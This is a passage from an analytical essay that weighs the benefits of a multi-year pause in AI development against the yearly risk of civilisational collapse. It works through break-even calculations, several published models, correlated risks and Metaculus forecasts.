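which here is about 0.54% a year. The forecasting tournament's estimates of global catastrophe work out at less than that, but some of the historical base rates are higher.

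The break-even point also depends on assumptions that people can reasonably dispute. With McAleese's figures, ten years of research would lower AI risk from 50% to 40%, and the break-even point would rise to 1.8% a year. If safe AI would remove only half the risk of collapse, the break-even point would be 1.1%, because the other half would remain with or without a pause. For someone who considers a collapse half as bad as an AI catastrophe, it would be about 1.2%.

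A shorter pause can be worthwhile when a ten-year one isn't. McAleese guesses that safety research makes roughly steady progress, but notes that its returns could diminish. A pause should end when another year would raise the risk of collapse by more than it lowered the risk from AI. If returns do diminish, so that AI risk starts at 10% and halves with every ten years of research, a 0.1% yearly risk of collapse puts that point at about 28 years, close to the length of the five powers' pact. At 0.5% it comes in less than six years, and above about 0.77% there should be no pause.

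Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches shorter pauses because he counts ordinary deaths during the wait as a harm. He considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average and might live far longer if superintelligence cured ageing. Their background risk of death is 2.5% a year, well above 0.54%. In his basic model, if the initial AI risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, the best delay is about eight months. If the initial risk is 5%, it is best to launch immediately. Bostrom leaves future generations out of this analysis, and anyone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would not count ordinary deaths in this way.

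### If the pause fails halfway

If the ten-year pause has a 50% chance of failing after five years, and developers would then build advanced AI straight away, the result depends on how much of the safety work survives and how dangerous the renewed race is.

| AI risk if the pause fails after five years | Chance of avoiding both disasters, at a 0.1% yearly risk of collapse | Break-even risk of collapse per year |
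|---|---|---|
| 7.5%: half the planned improvement | 93.0% | 0.54% |
| 10%: no improvement | 91.8% | 0.36% |
| 15%: a more dangerous race | 89.3% | 0 |

If five years of waiting brings half the benefit of ten, a failure hardly changes the case for trying, because people also spend only half as long exposed to the risk of collapse. In the bottom row, the pause is a mistake even if that risk is close to zero. If the risk is 0.1% a year, the pause in that row would be worth attempting only if its chance of failing were below about 43%. So the five governments should care about what they would leave behind if the pact failed, as well as how long it might last.

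### When to stop

A pause also leaves existing AI in use. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between AI that can automate all software engineering and AI that beats top experts at almost everything. Borrowing the AI Futures Project's judgements, he assumes that this takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The value of a month's pause is

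mA − w,

where A is the AI hazard still ahead, m is the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the hazard from a month of using existing models. If research achieves nothing, m is zero and a pause only adds danger.

At the start of the 18 months, a month's research removes about 8% of the hazard ahead and existing models are fairly safe, so pausing is very valuable. After about 16 months, pausing with the usual amount of safety research does more harm than good, because the models in use are dangerous by then and little hazard is left to reduce.

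Gan leaves out war and pandemics, but they are easy to add to w. A 1% yearly risk of collapse adds about 0.0008 a month, whereas a month's pause at the start saves 0.117. The risk of collapse barely matters in his scenario because he assumes that AI is very dangerous and safety research very productive. People who argue about the risk of collapse may have a more important disagreement about those two assumptions.

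Bostrom would often prefer to move quickly until AGI is possible and then pause briefly before releasing it, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. Gan's model gives this limited support. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months, and half of what researchers learn early loses its value, the best time for a year-long pause moves from the start to the tenth month. But this lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%. Bostrom also warns that the world could become more dangerous around then, if nearly general AI helps people make biological weapons or raises the stakes enough to cause a major war.

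### The pause changes the risk of collapse

The calculations so far assume a fixed risk of collapse, but a pause could change that risk. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that destabilising advances in AI could make war between great powers more likely, and that widely available AI could help small groups cause catastrophes. They expect states to sabotage a rival that tries to dominate through AI. If they are right, a pact that ended the AI race could lower the risk of collapse while the pact lasted.

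A pause could also raise the risk of collapse. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes how a pause might lead governments to accuse each other of cheating and come into conflict, or cause a recession that makes countries more hostile. People would also go without advanced AI's help in preventing wars and countering new diseases. So the break-even point should be compared with the risk of collapse during a pause, which could be higher or lower than today's.

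The risk of collapse also affects the chance of a pause. McAleese thinks war and climate change are unlikely to end humanity by themselves, but they could make it much harder for countries to cooperate on AI. A war over Taiwan would do this and also cut off most of the world's advanced chips. It could therefore end the five powers' pact and still delay AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted this delay. A delay caused by war would probably be worth less than an equally long one agreed in advance, because safety researchers need chips too and the surviving governments would trust each other less.

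### Why multiplying the odds can go wrong

Suppose the pact has a 60% chance of lasting ten years, and there is an 80% chance of no war over Taiwan in that time. If such a war would always end the pact, the pact can last only if there is no war, so the chance of both is 60%. Multiplying the two chances gives 48%, which is too low because the 60% already includes the risk of war.

Risks can also rise together when they share a cause. In the next example, an AI catastrophe and a collapse from some other cause each have a 10% chance by 2050. In the middle column, the two disasters are independent. In the last column, there is a 20% chance that countries coordinate badly, which makes each disaster 40% likely, and an 80% chance that they coordinate well, which makes each 2.5% likely. Each disaster still has a 10% chance overall (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5%).

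| Outcome by 2050 | Independent risks | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe only | 9% | 6.75% |
| Other collapse only | 9% | 6.75% |
| Both | 1% | 3.25% |
| Neither | 81% | 83.25% |
| **At least one** | **19%** | **16.75%** |

The shared cause makes it more than three times as likely that both disasters happen, but it lowers the chance of at least one because they coincide more often. Multiplying the chances of escaping each disaster gives an 81% chance of escaping both, which is slightly too low here. If one disaster prevented the other, as when a collapse stops anyone from building advanced AI, the chance of at least one would be 20%.

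The total changes by only a few points, but the shared cause greatly affects what people should do. Eliminating only the AI risk would leave a 10% chance of disaster in either column. In the last column, ensuring that countries coordinate well would cut that chance to about 5%. Improving coordination would be the better choice if poor coordination really causes both disasters, but it would achieve much less if poor coordination is mostly a symptom of something else, such as hostility between the great powers.

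### What a joint forecast leaves open

Forecasters can estimate the combined outcome directly instead of multiplying probabilities. In *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence* (2024), Metaculus asks for the chance of reaching 2050 with neither AGI nor a major global conflict. The answer was 5% in November 2025, based on 99 forecasters, and also 5% in October 2024. The mean in October 2024 was 16.2%, so some forecasters must have given answers much higher than the median.

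The other 95% includes every future in which AGI arrives, however well things go, so it is not the chance of disaster. The 5% figure is probably so low mainly because many Metaculus forecasters expect AGI in the early 2030s.

A separate forecast helps divide up the 95%. Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* stood at 22% in September 2026, down from 25% in June, which implies a 78% chance of no world war. If a world war and a "major global conflict" are the same thing, and the forecasts are consistent despite their different dates and forecasters, subtracting the 5% without AGI leaves a 73% chance of AGI and no world war.

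The two forecasts don't determine how the remaining 22% divides between wars with AGI and wars without it. If war and AGI are independent, the chance of reaching 2050 without AGI is 5%/78%, or about 6%. If every world war prevented AGI, that chance would be 27%. Narrowing the range would require another forecast, such as how likely AGI is if a world war happens.

It also matters whether a war comes before or after AGI. The page for Metaculus' *Will the world remain "normal" through 2030, according to specified criteria?* (2024) also lists a question on whether there will have been a third world war five years after AGI, which stood at 8% in September 2025. A 22% chance by 2050 averages about 5% per five-year period. The 8% suggests that forecasters expect the years after AGI to be unusually dangerous, but only if it excludes wars that start before AGI.

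The 5% also doesn't show why AGI would fail to arrive. A future could count as "yes" because the five powers kept their pact, because AGI proved too difficult, or because a pandemic destroyed civilisation in 2035 without any war.
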